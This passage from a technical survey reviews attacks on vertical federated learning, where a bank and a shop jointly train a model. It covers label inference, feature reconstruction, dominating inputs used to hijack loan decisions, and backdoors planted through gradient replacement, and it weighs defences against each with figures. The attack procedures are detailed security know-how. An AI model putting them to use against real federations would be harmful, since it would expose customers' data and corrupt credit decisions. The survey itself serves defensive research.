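where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is what remains once $Z$ is known. For a yes-or-no label with equally common answers, it ranges from 0 bits, if the output is unrelated to the label, to 1 bit, if the output settles it. Liu and colleagues estimated this for every layer of models trained on five image datasets. The highest value in the top model was between 13 and 307 times the highest value in the bottom models, and the ratio grew with the number of parties.

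These ratios probably reflect how easy it is to find information about the true labels at each layer, which matters to an attacker who has to find it with a few labelled samples. They can't be literal amounts of that information. In some of the tests, there was one passive party and the active party had no features, so the top model had only the passive party's embedding to work from, and calculating something from an embedding can't add information about the true label. Liu and colleagues prove that information increases with depth, but their proof treats the label as a product of the top model's last layer, which is true of the model's predictions but not of the true labels.

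The second piece of evidence is a test called task reassignment, in which Liu and colleagues merged classes so that the labels no longer matched the natural groups, then trained new models and attacked them. For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST became odd or even, and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 became five pairs, with cats and dogs as "pets". The joint models stayed about as accurate as before, but the reported attack scores fell sharply. The score for the model completion attack fell from 93.9% on the ten digits to 18.7% on odd or even.

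However, 18.7% isn't the share of labels that the attacker got right. Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so Liu and colleagues divided each accuracy by the chance level of the new task and multiplied it by that of the original. Under this rule, a perfect attack on odd or even scores only $100\% \div 50\% \times 10\% = 20\%$. Undoing the conversion gives a different picture:

| Task | Chance level | Reported score | Actual accuracy |
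|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 10% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 50% | 18.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 10% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10, five pairs | 20% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

Some correction for chance is reasonable, since 93% accuracy is less impressive with two classes than with ten. One option is to divide the attacker's improvement over guessing by the largest improvement possible. By that measure, the attack's score fell only from 93% to 87% on MNIST and rose from 22% to 34% on CIFAR-10.

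A second attack, which groups embeddings by similarity, did fail on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. It scored 20.5% on the original task. On two of the three new tasks it scored just below 10%, which is no better than guessing, regardless of the number of classes.

Liu and colleagues also found that the mutual information between features and labels fell along with the attack scores. But merging classes always lowers the maximum possible mutual information, for example from 3.3 bits for ten equally common digits to 1 bit for odd or even. Some parallel decline would therefore occur whatever the bottom models had learned.

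The experiments on moving the cut between the bottom and top models are more convincing, because the task stays the same and the scores need no conversion. Liu and colleagues moved layers from the bottom model to the top model while keeping the total number of layers fixed. The table compares a cut at the second-to-last layer with one at the fifth-to-last. GTSRB contains 43 kinds of traffic sign.

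| Dataset | Completion, late cut | Completion, early cut | Grouping, late cut | Grouping, early cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 29.2% | 37.9% | 18.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 52.8% | 26.5% | 44.3% | 13.8% |
| SVHN | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 20.5% |
| GTSRB | 79.8% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 36.3% |

This protection changed the joint model's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. It also made five other defences, including differential privacy, more effective. But an attacker with a few labelled samples still did well on three of the five datasets.

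Cutting the model early also moves work to the active party and leaves the embeddings closer to the raw features. Liu and colleagues warn that this may help the active party reconstruct those features. In the extreme case, the bottom model has only one layer, and the earlier attack on such models recovered every 0-or-1 feature exactly.

The results of moving the cut support part of the 2026 argument, but Fu and colleagues' comparison with an untrained bottom model is hard to explain if bottom models learn nothing about labels. Both attackers had the same features and the same 40 labelled photos. The only difference was that one attacker's bottom model had been jointly trained, and that attacker scored 80% while the other scored 17%. The most likely explanation is that bottom models do learn to pick out features relevant to the labels, and that an attacker finds these harder to use when more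 layers or more parties lie between its own model and the prediction.

### Inferring labels without labelled examples

A label enumeration attack needs no labelled samples at all. As described by Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LEA*, the attacker sorts its own samples into as many clusters as there are classes and then tries every way of assigning labels to the clusters. Suppose the shop's customers fall into two clusters. The shop doesn't know which cluster contains the people who repay, so it proceeds as follows:

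1. It makes two copies of its starting model, one for each possible assignment of labels.
2. It trains each copy for one round and records the gradient.
3. It compares both gradients with the one from the real joint training.
4. It keeps the copy with the closer match and trains it fully.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. On a breast cancer dataset with a trainable top model, the correct assignment scored 0.87 and the reversed one −0.70.

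With ten classes, trying every assignment would require 3,628,800 copies, which Jiang and colleagues estimate would take about three years. They reduce this to 190 copies by working on two clusters at a time, and their attack on ten digits took 82 minutes. It recovered 94.0% of the digits when the top model only added the parties' outputs and 82.8% when the top model was trainable. On tumours, accuracy was between 91.5% and 96.5%. On a credit dataset it ranged from 81% to 94%, but always guessing the most common label would score about 91%, because about ten in eleven people have that label.

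The attacker has to know the task and the number of classes. If the top model is trainable, the attack also assumes that the active party initialises it with only positive weights. Common initialisation methods use both positive and negative weights, so an active party can break this assumption without any special defence.

Label enumeration is consistent with the 2026 re-examination. It works only when the attacker's features group naturally by label, and Liu and colleagues say label attacks depend on this. When the attacker had a single feature of the credit data, its clusters matched only 48.7% of the labels and the attack's accuracy was 50.8%. The attack would probably also fail if the task were to classify digit images as odd or even, because grouping the images into two clusters is unlikely to separate odd digits from even ones.

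In the tumour tests, the clusters matched 92% to 93% of the labels before joint training began. The gradient then revealed only which cluster was malignant, which a single labelled patient would usually have revealed too. In Fu and colleagues' tests, model completion drew far more information from joint training. Jiang and colleagues report that their attack greatly outperforms model completion, but they ran model completion without the labelled samples it needs.

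One proposed defence is for the active party to secretly swap the labels before training and swap the predictions back afterwards. If the classes are equally common, the attacker can then only guess which cluster has which label. In the credit data, however, the attacker can identify the clusters by their size, and a few labelled samples would also reveal the swap.

### Why encrypting messages doesn't protect the labels

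In the encrypted protocols described earlier, each party can read only the gradient for its own parameters, averaged over a batch. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* that this average can still reveal every label when the top model only adds the parties' outputs.

Suppose the last layer of the shop's bottom model receives the numbers (2, 1) for Ana and (1, 3) for Ben. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of their scores for class 1. The shop doesn't see $a$ or $b$, but after decryption it learns the combined gradient for its two weights, (−0.8, 0.1). (Averaging would halve both numbers, without changing any signs.) Therefore

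$$2a + b = -0.8, \qquad a + 3b = 0.1,$$

which gives $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.2$. Only the true class has a negative gradient, so Ana belongs to class 1 and Ben doesn't.

Let $Q$ be the gradient that the attacker receives, $A$ the inputs to its last layer and $U$ the hidden gradients for individual samples, so that $Q = UA$. The attacker knows $Q$ and $A$, and it can solve for $U$ if the batch is no larger than the number of inputs to the layer and no sample's inputs are a linear combination of the others'. Batching gives more protection when data is split by samples, because the server doesn't know the clients' features. When data is split by features, the attacker knows its own features and can use them to separate the samples' gradients.

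With larger batches, the attacker has more unknowns than equations, but it only has to find the negative entry for each sample. It uses gradient inversion, adjusting its guesses at the labels and the other party's outputs until they fit the gradient it received. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' 2021 attack, which needed no labelled samples, recovered 97.7% of the labels with batches of 128 and 89.3% with batches of 2,048.

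A trainable top model blocks this method, but not every attack on encrypted training. *Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called VFLRecon, which exploits changes in the attacker's own bottom model. The attacker needs to know the design of the whole model and have about 1,000 complete samples, with labels and all parties' features. It uses these to simulate the federation privately, recording how its bottom model changes at each step and which labels and features caused the change. It then trains another network to work backwards from the changes to the labels and features, and applies this network during the real training.

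The encryption in these tests hid the passive party's embeddings from the active party. But each party still needed readable gradients to update its own bottom model, and VFLRecon uses those gradients. Across six datasets, it recovered 85% to 92% of the labels with encryption and 86% to 91% without. A network trained on the same complete samples, but using only the attacker's own features, recovered 55% to 72%. VFLRecon also reconstructed the other party's features, with a mean squared error of 0.01 to 0.05 under encryption, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 for the network that used only the attacker's features.

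A thousand complete samples is a lot to assume, because the shop and the bank each have only part of every record. Zhu and colleagues suggest buying data from a broker or another participant, or inventing samples and labelling them with the trained model. The second option would work only if an earlier round of training had already produced that model.

### Changing the gradients or the labels

Encryption still leaves each party with a gradient it can read, so the active party can limit what that gradient reveals only by changing it. Zhu and colleagues' defence, VFLDefender, scales the gradient at the top model's output and replaces each entry with a random number of the same sign. This hides the size of the model's error on each sample but preserves the signs, which give the direction of the update.

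The results below are for Criteo. Marvell is an earlier defence that adds noise to hide labels in yes-or-no tasks. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of differential privacy. Including one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$.

| Defence | Loss of model accuracy (points) | Labels recovered | Error of reconstructed features |
|---|---|---|---|
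| None | – | 91.2% | 0.07 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 38.2 | 53.1% | 0.18 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 100$ | 29.3 | 56.7% | 0.17 |
| Marvell | 2.4 | 82.4% | 0.09 |
| VFLDefender | 1.3 | 58.3% | 0.17 |
| Attacker's own features only | – | 55.4% | 0.19 |

Differential privacy stopped the attack but ruined the model, even though its formal guarantee was weak. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the probability of an output can differ by a factor of about 22,000 between neighboring datasets. Plain noise also damaged the model when it was large enough to hinder the attack. On a motor diagnostics dataset, noise with a variance of 0.001 lowered accuracy by one point and left the attack at 85%. A variance of 0.01 reduced the attack to 57% but lowered accuracy by 30 points.

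VFLDefender has a much better balance in these tests. However, it keeps the signs of the gradient, so it depends on a trainable top model to mix them. An attacker could also include VFLDefender in its private simulation and train its network on the altered gradients. The reported tests kept the earlier attack settings, so they don't measure how well the defence works against this attack.

The 2021 batch study instead changed the labels. Its defence, a confusional autoencoder, is a small network that turns each true label into a mixture of classes. The label "dog" might become half dog and half cat. The active party trains on the mixtures, then converts the predictions back. Liu and colleagues tested the autoencoder on CIFAR-10, alone and combined with the rounding defence. Each cell gives the attack's accuracy followed by the joint model's.

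| Defence | Batch attack, no labelled samples | Model completion, 40 labelled samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% / 81.5% | 69.8% / 81.1% |
| Noise | 14.4% / 46.9% | 30.6% / 51.7% |
| Rounding | 89.0% / 71.1% | 25.2% / 67.1% |
| Confusional autoencoder | 26.3% / 80.6% | 66.1% / 80.1% |
| Autoencoder and rounding | 6.0% / 74.3% | 31.7% / 79.3% |

The autoencoder works well against an attacker without labelled samples, but an attacker that has some can learn how the false labels relate to the true ones. Rounding weakens model completion, which relies on labelled samples, but leaves the signs that the batch attack needs. An active party that doesn't know whether the attacker has labelled samples would need both defences, which together lower accuracy by about two to seven points. These studies used different models and settings, so their figures are hard to compare, which is one reason for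 benchmarks such as VFLAIR.

### Steering bottom models to reveal features

The active party can do more than observe, because it sends the gradients that train everyone else's bottom models. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *URVFL*, study a malicious active party that uses them to make the passive parties' features recoverable. The attacker has complete samples from the same kind of population, a tenth as many as in the training data. The attack has three stages:

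1. Before joint training, the attacker trains an encoder and a decoder on its complete samples. The encoder turns the passive parties' features into embeddings. The decoder turns those embeddings, together with the attacker's own, back into features.
2. During joint training, it replaces the top model with a classifier that judges each embedding's label and whether the embedding came from the encoder or from a passive party. The gradients it sends push the passive parties' embeddings to look as if they came from the encoder and had the correct label.
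3. Once the passive parties' bottom models imitate the encoder, the attacker feeds their embeddings to its decoder and obtains their features.

An honest-but-curious attacker can try to copy the victim's bottom model by training a substitute, as in the earlier attack PCAT. URVFL instead turns the victim's bottom model into a copy of the attacker's encoder. Yao and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the two models' embeddings, which is 0 for embeddings in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. On MNIST the distance was 0.35 for PCAT and 0.03 for URVFL. By this measure, a URVFL attacker ends up with a close copy of the victim's model, but it would still need the victim's features to use the copy for predictions.

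The earlier proof about rotated features assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the features. In URVFL, the attacker has thousands of examples of real features, so URVFL doesn't contradict the proof.

Earlier malicious attacks ignored the labels, which made them easy to detect. Yao and colleagues tested URVFL against two detectors. SplitGuard occasionally trains on a batch with random labels and checks that the gradients differ from usual. Gradient Scrutinizer checks that gradients differ more between samples with different labels than between samples with the same label. Because URVFL's gradients depend on the labels, its average scores passed both checks, though individual scores fell below one detector's threshold early in training on two image datasets. Both detectors need labels, which passive parties normally don't have, so a real victim might be unable to run them.

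The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructed features. FSHA is an earlier malicious attack. In the second column, SplitGuard detects it and then stops the training. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and the credit features are scaled to a variance of 1.

| Data | FSHA, no detector | FSHA with SplitGuard | URVFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.054 | 0.516 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 0.177 | 0.030 |
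| Tiny ImageNet (photos) | 0.103 | 0.311 | 0.070 |
| Credit | 0.503 | 0.788 | 0.419 |

Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1 on the credit data, so URVFL recovered a good deal of information there but not exact values. On another tabular dataset, RT_IOT2022, its error was 1.38, and every other attack tested did about as badly or worse. A fixed guess might have done better than any of them. The attack's success on images is therefore a poor guide to how well it would recover a bank customer's spending.

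The attacker's prior knowledge made a large difference. When the attacker's encoder used plain fully connected layers instead of the victim's type of network, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.030 to 0.255. With complete samples of the wrong kind, such as pictures of clothing instead of digits, the error on MNIST was between 0.11 and 0.23. Complete samples beyond a tenth of the training set helped the attacker little. Dividing the features among more victims made reconstruction harder.

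Passive parties can protect themselves by altering their embeddings. NoPeek trains the bottom model both to do its normal task and to reduce the statistical dependence between embeddings and features. On MNIST, giving the second goal 95% of the weight raised URVFL's error only from 0.013 to 0.028 and lowered the accuracy of honest training from 99.1% to 94.7%. Giving it all the weight stopped the attack, but accuracy fell to 69.0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 raised the error to 0.047 and lowered accuracy to 94.0%. With this noise, reconstructed pixels were typically off by about 11% of their range, compared with 6% without it, so the digits would probably still have been readable despite the loss of accuracy.

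## Experiments on manipulating predictions after training

A passive party can also change the joint model's answers after training honestly. It takes part in every prediction, so it can start sending false values once training is over. Clients with their own full copy of the model don't face this risk. *HASSLE* (2025) calls such attacks hijacking and considers only passive parties as attackers, since an active party can change the answer directly.

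### Inputs that fix the answer

Pang and colleagues study what they call adversarial dominating inputs, which fix the joint prediction almost regardless of what the other parties submit. Let $f$ be the score that the joint model gives to the attacker's chosen label. The attacker's input $x_A^*$ is dominating if

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x_B}\big[f(x_A^*, x_B)\big] \leq \epsilon,$$

where $x_B$ ranges over the other parties' normal inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small number.

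Suppose the bank and the shop add their contributions to get the log-odds of repayment, and the bank's contributions run from −2 to 2. If the shop sends 0.5, the probability of repayment is between 0.18 and 0.92, depending on the bank's data. If the shop sends 8, the probability is above 0.997 whatever the bank's data.

The proof that such inputs exist uses the same idea. In logistic regression, an attacker whose features can take any value can push the weighted sum arbitrarily far in one direction. The logistic function is nearly flat at such extremes, so the variance shrinks towards zero. For neural networks, the proof covers a top model with a single layer that outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. The attacker makes the sum so negative that the other party's data can rarely raise it above zero.

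Real features have limited ranges, so the result depends on how far the attacker can move the sum. If the shop's contribution can't exceed 1, the probability still ranges from 0.27 to 0.95, so the bank's data determines the outcome in many cases.

An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. When features are split between parties, such an input usually works only in combination with the data the other party holds on that customer. The shop can't see the bank's data on an applicant, so an input that works with almost any bank record is more useful to the shop. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors when added to many different images. It normally alters the whole image, but the attacker here controls only its own part of the input.

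### Finding dominating inputs

The attacker starts with one of its real inputs and a small sample of the other party's inputs. For each input in the sample, it computes a change to its own input that raises the score of the chosen label and makes the output less sensitive to the other party's features. It adds these changes to its input until that input dominates the prediction.

Twenty of the other party's half-images, or 0.03% of MNIST, were enough to produce inputs that dominated 95% of that party's test data. So few are enough because the changes needed for different images point in similar directions. When Pang and colleagues kept only the five main directions, the inputs still dominated more than 80% of the other party's data on MNIST and nearly all of it on CIFAR-10.

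In the realistic version of the attack, the attacker doesn't know the other party's model, so it estimates the sensitivity by comparing the joint predictions for two nearly identical records held by the other party. To get such pairs, a dishonest fintech company would recruit a few people who also use the bank. These people would share their bank records with the company and then give the bank slightly altered versions, for example through a second account.

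Pang and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. For five of them, the table below shows how many of the attacker's inputs dominated at least 95% of the other party's test inputs. "Limited changes" means that each feature's change stays within its variance in the attacker's normal data. In the last column, the attacker knows only the range of the other party's features and makes up the 20 records.

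| Data | Unaltered inputs | Any change | Limited changes | Limited changes, made-up records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 0.0% | 45.2% | 40.0% | 14.9% |
| Credit | 25.0% | 99.0% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| Vehicle shapes | 0.9% | 96.4% | 87.1% | 57.2% |
| MNIST | 0.9% | 78.8% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 97.7% | 91.3% | 69.3% |

On MNIST, universal perturbations fooled the model on about 90% of images, but none of the resulting inputs reached the 95% threshold. By comparison, 33.9% of inputs from the limited attack and 0.2% of ordinary adversarial examples reached it.

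The credit result is much weaker than it looks. About five in six customers in that dataset belong to the same class, so an input can "dominate" just by letting the model predict that class, as it usually does. A quarter of unaltered inputs dominated, as did 52.7% of random ones, almost the same share as in the limited attack. In the other four datasets, few or no unaltered inputs dominated.

Made-up records also help the attacker less than the last column suggests. The attacker no longer has to know any real bank records, but it still needs joint predictions for the made-up ones, so someone has to get those records into the bank's system.

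Companies can search for dominating inputs in their own systems with fuzz testing, which means trying many altered inputs and building on the promising ones. All parties cooperate. The other party reports a single number for how much its data affected the prediction, and the search keeps an altered input if this number falls. The search found 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours, counting separate runs at thresholds of 95% and 99%. An outside attacker couldn't run it, because it depends on the other party's reports.

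### The attacker's share of the features

Pang and colleagues also varied how many of the 28 columns of each MNIST image the attacker held. Fewer than 1% of the attacker's unaltered inputs dominated the prediction when it held 14 columns, compared with 72.4% when it held 19. A party with most of the useful data can therefore decide the predictions without an attack, so Pang and colleagues recommend that parties contribute similar amounts.

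Dividing the data evenly among more parties made the attack harder. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model and could make only limited changes, the success rate on MNIST fell from 34.5% with two parties to 9.4% with three and 3.2% with five. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 98.9% with two parties to 49.3% with five. The two-party figures are probably more relevant, since most real designs have two parties.

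In a tree model, an attacker that holds a node can alter the feature used there to send a customer down either branch, but it cannot affect the predictions for customers who never reach one of its nodes.

### Payment as a motive

Some federations pay each party for every prediction according to how much its data contributed. A dominating input makes the other parties' data seem useless, so the attacker can collect most of the payment even if it doesn't care about the prediction itself.

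The systems that Pang and colleagues tested had no payment function, so they estimated contributions from how sensitive the output was to each party's features. The attacker's share of the reward rose from 43% with normal inputs to 83% with dominating inputs on MNIST, and from 49% to 86% on NUS-WIDE. But the attack works by reducing this sensitivity, so the test favours the attacker. On a task of answering questions about images, they also measured contributions by swapping in other images or questions and seeing how the answer changed. The attacker's share rose from 51% to 100%.

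A payment rule that accounted for later outcomes would be harder to exploit. If the bank paid the shop only after it knew who had repaid, an input that made every customer look reliable would earn the shop little. The delay might be years for a loan but only seconds for an advertising click.

*PVF-FD* (2025) keeps the embeddings encrypted while detecting free-riding, a related fraud in which a party collects the benefits without making a real contribution. A party that dominates the predictions is the opposite case, because its embeddings have too much influence.

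### Replaying and generating embeddings

An attacker may also want to change the result for a particular person. In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) imagine a company that supplies data to a bank and secretly sells loan approvals. They propose two ways the company could produce these approvals.

In the replay attack, the company looks for customers whom the joint model confidently classifies as good borrowers and stores the embeddings it sent for them. When someone pays for an approval, the company sends one of the stored embeddings instead of that person's own. The bank would have difficulty detecting the swap, because the stored embedding comes from a real customer. Comparing it with the bank's own data helps only if the two parties' features overlap.

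The generation attack builds a stronger embedding by trial and error. It starts with a list of zeros and picks one entry at random. Suppose that with this entry at 0.01, the model gives "default" a probability of 0.650 and "repay" 0.350, a gap of 0.300. At −0.01, the gap is 0.304. The slope is

$$\frac{0.300 - 0.304}{0.02} = -0.2,$$

so raising the entry narrows the gap. The attacker raises it and moves on to another. The experiments allowed 300 such steps, or 600 joint predictions. The attacker prepares the embedding in advance, because an applicant may be able to apply only once.

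With honest training, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time on three yes-or-no tasks (company bankruptcy, advertising clicks and film reviews) once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it needed more than half of the features. On photos of facial expressions, it reached 99% only with 90% of the features.

An attacker with fewer features can prepare the model during training. It adds the same random noise to its embeddings for 1% of the samples in the target class, so that the top model learns to associate the noise with that class. The generation attack then starts from the noise instead of zeros. With this preparation, an attacker with 10% of the features succeeded nearly 90% of the time on a binary classifier. The noise alone usually didn't change predictions, unlike the triggers in successful backdoor attacks. On CIFAR-10, with half the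 features, the preparation raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90% and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%.

The attack's success on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the original class and the class the attacker wants predicted. The main tests tried to change predictions from airplane to automobile. Qiu and colleagues also tried all 90 pairs of classes with 30% of the features. The attack changed predictions from horse to deer in 87.2% of cases, but from horse to automobile in only 0.01%. The success rate for airplane to automobile was 56.7%, compared with an average of about 21% over all pairs, so the main tests used an unusually easy pair.

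Adding parties helped the attacker in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the reverse of what Pang and colleagues found. Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share of the features at 10% and gave each new party another 10%, taken from the party with the labels. That party held 90% of the features when there were two parties, and the same 10% as everyone else when there were ten. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the attacker's share shrank as parties joined. Both results together suggest that the attacker's share relative to the others' matters more than the number of parties.

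The share of features an attacker holds only roughly indicates how much it can influence predictions. On a dataset of Android apps, the replay attack succeeded every time when the attacker held the table of permissions, but only 22% of the time when it held the written descriptions. The generation attack succeeded every time with either.

### Countermeasures at prediction time

Qiu and colleagues first tried normalisation, which rescales each party's embedding to a standard size before it enters the top model. This removes the advantage of sending very large numbers and disrupts the small steps of the generation attack. On the bankruptcy data, it cut the success rate from over 99% to 30% when the attacker held 10% of the features and had prepared during training. On MNIST, the rate fell from 85% to zero when the attacker held 30% of the features. But the attacks still worked when the attacker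 held more than half the features. A replayed embedding keeps its meaning after normalisation because its size was already normal.

The experiments also tested dropout, which randomly sets some of the top model's values to zero during training so that the model relies less on any one pattern. Dropout hardly affected the attacks on the bankruptcy and advertising data. It stopped the generation attack on images, but only because the joint model's accuracy had collapsed.

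Adversarial training did little against dominating inputs. When changes to the input were limited, the attack's success rate fell only from 34.5% to 33.4% on MNIST and rose from 87.6% to 96.0% on the credit data. Pang and colleagues also trained the model further on dominating inputs they had already found, which neutralised 64.2% of them on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on accuracy. However, this further training worked by giving the other party more influence, which that party could later abuse, and an attacker could still search for new inputs.

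Detection had mixed results. A classifier could barely distinguish the limited-change inputs from normal ones, scoring 0.54 where guessing scores 0.5. Clustering the embeddings worked better and was right between 60% and 85% of the time at the 95% threshold. However, this method needed examples of known dominating inputs to learn which clusters were suspicious, and the test set contained as many attacks as normal inputs. If only one application in a thousand were an attack, a detector with 85% accuracy on both kinds would raise about 176 false alarms for every attack it caught.

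VFLMonitor, a defence against backdoors, also works at prediction time. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the active party uses the $k$ classes that each party's data makes most likely to detect an attack, then tries to restore the correct prediction. The choice of $k$ balances missed attacks against false alarms, and the best value differs between datasets. The original evaluation used artificially split data and tested the defence against only a few attacks. Zhao and colleagues later retested it in their own benchmark.

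Such a check is hard to tune. A loan decision, for example, has only two classes, so $k = 2$ covers every possible answer and only $k = 1$ is informative. Suppose one party sees large unpaid debts and predicts a default, while two others see nothing wrong. A rule that treats disagreement as suspicious would flag the party with the most important evidence. The recovery methods that rely on overlapping features avoid this problem only when the honest parties' embeddings can be predicted from one another.

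Qiu and colleagues suggest fixing a central embedding for each class during training and rejecting embeddings that are too far from all of them. This could catch many generated embeddings, but it would probably miss replayed ones, because a typical good borrower's embedding should lie close to the central embedding for good borrowers.

### Access to predictions and records

Most of these attacks require the attacker to see the joint model's probabilities. Qiu and colleagues consider this reasonable because a party may need the probabilities to make its own decisions or check its payment. Zhao and colleagues reject the assumption because the protocol gives passive parties no access to the top model. A bank has little reason to tell a shop an applicant's exact chance of repayment, and it could pay the shop without disclosing it.

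Withholding the probabilities makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Qiu and colleagues tested an attacker that saw no predictions but knew the labels of 1% of the training samples. As before, the attacker added noise during training. It also trained a substitute for the top model on its own embeddings and used the substitute to design the false embedding. The attack still worked well when the attacker held more than half of the features, or 30% on yes-or-no tasks. Applicants who cooperate with the attacker could also report whether the bank approved them, although a yes or no is much less informative than a probability.

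The number of predictions needed is another obstacle. The active party normally decides when to make one, and 600 requests about a few existing customers would look odd at a bank. The cooperating users in Pang and colleagues' attack can easily alter a form they fill in themselves, but changing a debt or a salary payment by a small, chosen amount takes a real transaction. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a bank might discover the scheme if it investigated its users' data.

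Later work tries to relax these assumptions. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* argues that most attacks need queries to the server, complete test samples or labelled images from the training domain. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that earlier attacks don't account for the anomaly detectors an active party might run, and presents an attack designed for a system with a detector.

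All of these attacks also assume that a party can submit whatever it likes. The tampering attack in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* lowered the joint model's accuracy by 34.49% on average, and existing defences didn't detect it effectively. Qiu and colleagues' paper includes an even simpler attack as a baseline. The attacker takes its embedding for one sample from the target class, multiplies it by a number such as 10 and sends the result. This worked when the attacker held more than half of the features, and it doesn't require probabilities or repeated predictions. A shop could try it if it knew one customer who had repaid a loan.

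## Experiments on backdoors planted during training

During training, a party can plant a backdoor by teaching the top model to link a trigger, such as a mark on the features or a pattern of numbers in the embedding, to the prediction the party wants. A party that waits until after training to attack can exploit only what the top model has already learned.

### Marking samples without changing their labels

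In a sample split, a dishonest client can plant a backdoor with its own rows. Suppose the southern bank wants anyone with exactly 13 online orders a month to pass as a good borrower. It relabels such customers as having repaid and trains on those rows. Because it has the whole model, it can test the backdoor before sending its update. The main obstacle is averaging, which the bank can overcome by scaling up its update. Several clients can also share the work. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes an earlier attack called DBA, in which each malicious client trains on a different piece of the trigger so that the clients' updates don't look suspiciously alike.

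A shop that supplies only features can't change customers' labels, but it can falsify the training of its own bottom model so that customers with the trigger look like members of the target class. It can also put the trigger on customers who already belong to that class. For example, if the shop adds the same small pattern to the embeddings of people who repay, the top model learns from the bank's correct labels to treat the pattern as a sign of repayment. The shop can later add the pattern to the embedding of someone deep in debt. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because all the labels are true. The shop first has to find out who repays, so most of these attacks begin with label inference. After that, its task is easier than the southern bank's because nothing dilutes its embeddings.

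### Replacing gradients

Liu, Yi and Chen tested backdoors against both simple and trainable top models. If the top model only adds the parties' outputs, the attacker can read each label from the signs of the gradient and can also replace the gradient. In the earlier example, the predicted probabilities are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the true class is 2, so the active party returns (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). An attacker who wants class 1 instead updates its bottom model with (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), the gradient this sample would produce if its label were class 1. The active party doesn't see the change because each party applies its gradients in private.

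The gradient-replacement attack doesn't involve reading labels, but the attacker needs one clean sample that it knows to be in the target class. The attacker records the gradient that the active party returns for this sample, multiplies it by a factor $\gamma$ (10 in the main experiments) and uses the result for every sample with the trigger. Its bottom model then learns to treat those samples as members of the target class.

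A trainable top model can undo this. It receives the altered embeddings with the true labels, so it can learn that they belong to, say, animals. During training, the attacker therefore sends random numbers close to zero for samples with the trigger, which gives the top model nothing useful to learn about them. The attacker sends the altered embeddings only when the model makes predictions.

Two passive parties held the features, and the active party held only the labels. On MNIST, the attacker held the lower half of each digit and turned four pixels white in 600 of the 60,000 training images. On NUS-WIDE, a dataset of tagged photos, the attacker held the text features and used as its trigger a tag that 152 of the 60,000 training photos already had. It wanted the model to classify photos with this tag as "buildings", although only three of the 152 showed buildings and 125 showed animals. When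 the top model only added the passive parties' outputs, the attack succeeded on both datasets and the model remained accurate on ordinary samples.

Liu, Yi and Chen then tried several defences:

- **A trainable layer.** The 32-node layer that they recommend against label leakage stopped the backdoor on MNIST but not on NUS-WIDE.
- **Noise.** Studies of sample-partitioned learning had used noise and clipping (capping the size of updates) against backdoors. On NUS-WIDE, noise with a variance above 0.05 clearly weakened the backdoor over 20 runs, but it also lowered the model's accuracy. Clipping did less than noise.
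- **Sparsified gradients.** The active party sent only the largest entries of each gradient and saved the rest to add to later ones. Combined with the trainable layer, this weakened the backdoor on NUS-WIDE without reducing accuracy.

Clipping probably transfers poorly to vertical federated learning because a malicious passive party enlarges the gradient after receiving it, so the active party never handles the enlarged version. In federated averaging, a malicious client has to send its enlarged update to the server, which can clip it.

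Sparsification was also less effective than the 2020 results suggest. In the later RVFR experiments, which used this attack on the same photos, sparsification reduced the backdoor's success rate, but not to zero.

### Finding the target class by swapping embeddings

*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also starts from one known sample of the target class, but its attacker uses that sample to find others. The attacker sends the known sample's embedding in place of another sample's. If both samples belong to the target class, the prediction stays about right and the active party returns a small gradient. A large gradient suggests a different class. The attacker tries this on only a few likely samples per batch, such as 14 out of 128 on MNIST. With two parties, between 90% and 96% of the samples it selected were in the target class.

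The attacker then adds a pattern to the embeddings of these samples, in the positions that normally vary most. It randomly changes the pattern's strength and leaves out parts of it, so that the top model doesn't depend on an exact copy. Before planting the backdoor, the attacker trains its bottom model faster than usual so that the top model relies more on that bottom model, much like the malicious optimiser used for label inference.

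Bai and colleagues tested the attack on four image collections, a bank marketing dataset and a credit dataset. With two parties and 1% of the attacker's embeddings poisoned, the attack succeeded 92.8% to 100% of the time and lowered accuracy on ordinary samples by at most 1.4 percentage points. The backdoor stabilized after two to nine passes through the training data.

Adding parties reduced the attacker's share of the features and weakened the attack:

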